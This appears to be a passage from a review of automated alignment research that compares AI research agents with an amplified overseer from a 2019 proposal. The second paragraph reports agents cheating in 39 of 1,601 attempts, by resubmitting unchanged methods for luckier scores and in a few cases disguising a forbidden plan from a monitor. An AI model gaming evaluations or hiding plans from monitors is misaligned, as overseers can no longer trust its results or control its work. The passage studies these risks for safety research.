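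These agents still fall far short of an amplified overseer. People chose the faults, and benchmarks or an automated audit determined whether a method had worked. An overseer in the 2019 scheme has to judge that itself, including for failures that nobody has named. The agents also judge a model by its behaviour, whereas the overseer is supposed to examine the model's internals and estimate what it would do on inputs that nobody can produce. Finally, the agents are not built from copies of the model they train, so they do not test whether trust can pass from one round of distillation to the next.

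The agents were not fully trustworthy either. A check of 1,601 attempts found cheating in 39. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in a few it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the monitor. The researchers did not report any methods from these 39 attempts, and Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

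Honest agents could also mislead people. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that alignment research includes many vaguely defined tasks whose results are hard to check. Even without sabotage, automated research on these tasks could look convincing but contain critical errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a model that is not aligned. This is Hubinger's oversight problem applied to research, and benchmarks avoid it only on the tasks that have them.

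Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to optimise when a fault is too new or too rare for anyone to have built a benchmark for it. As one remedy, they suggest developing the methods of Angell and colleagues until estimates of very rare failures are accurate enough to train against. The agents would then reduce an estimated probability of failure, as in Hubinger's penalty.
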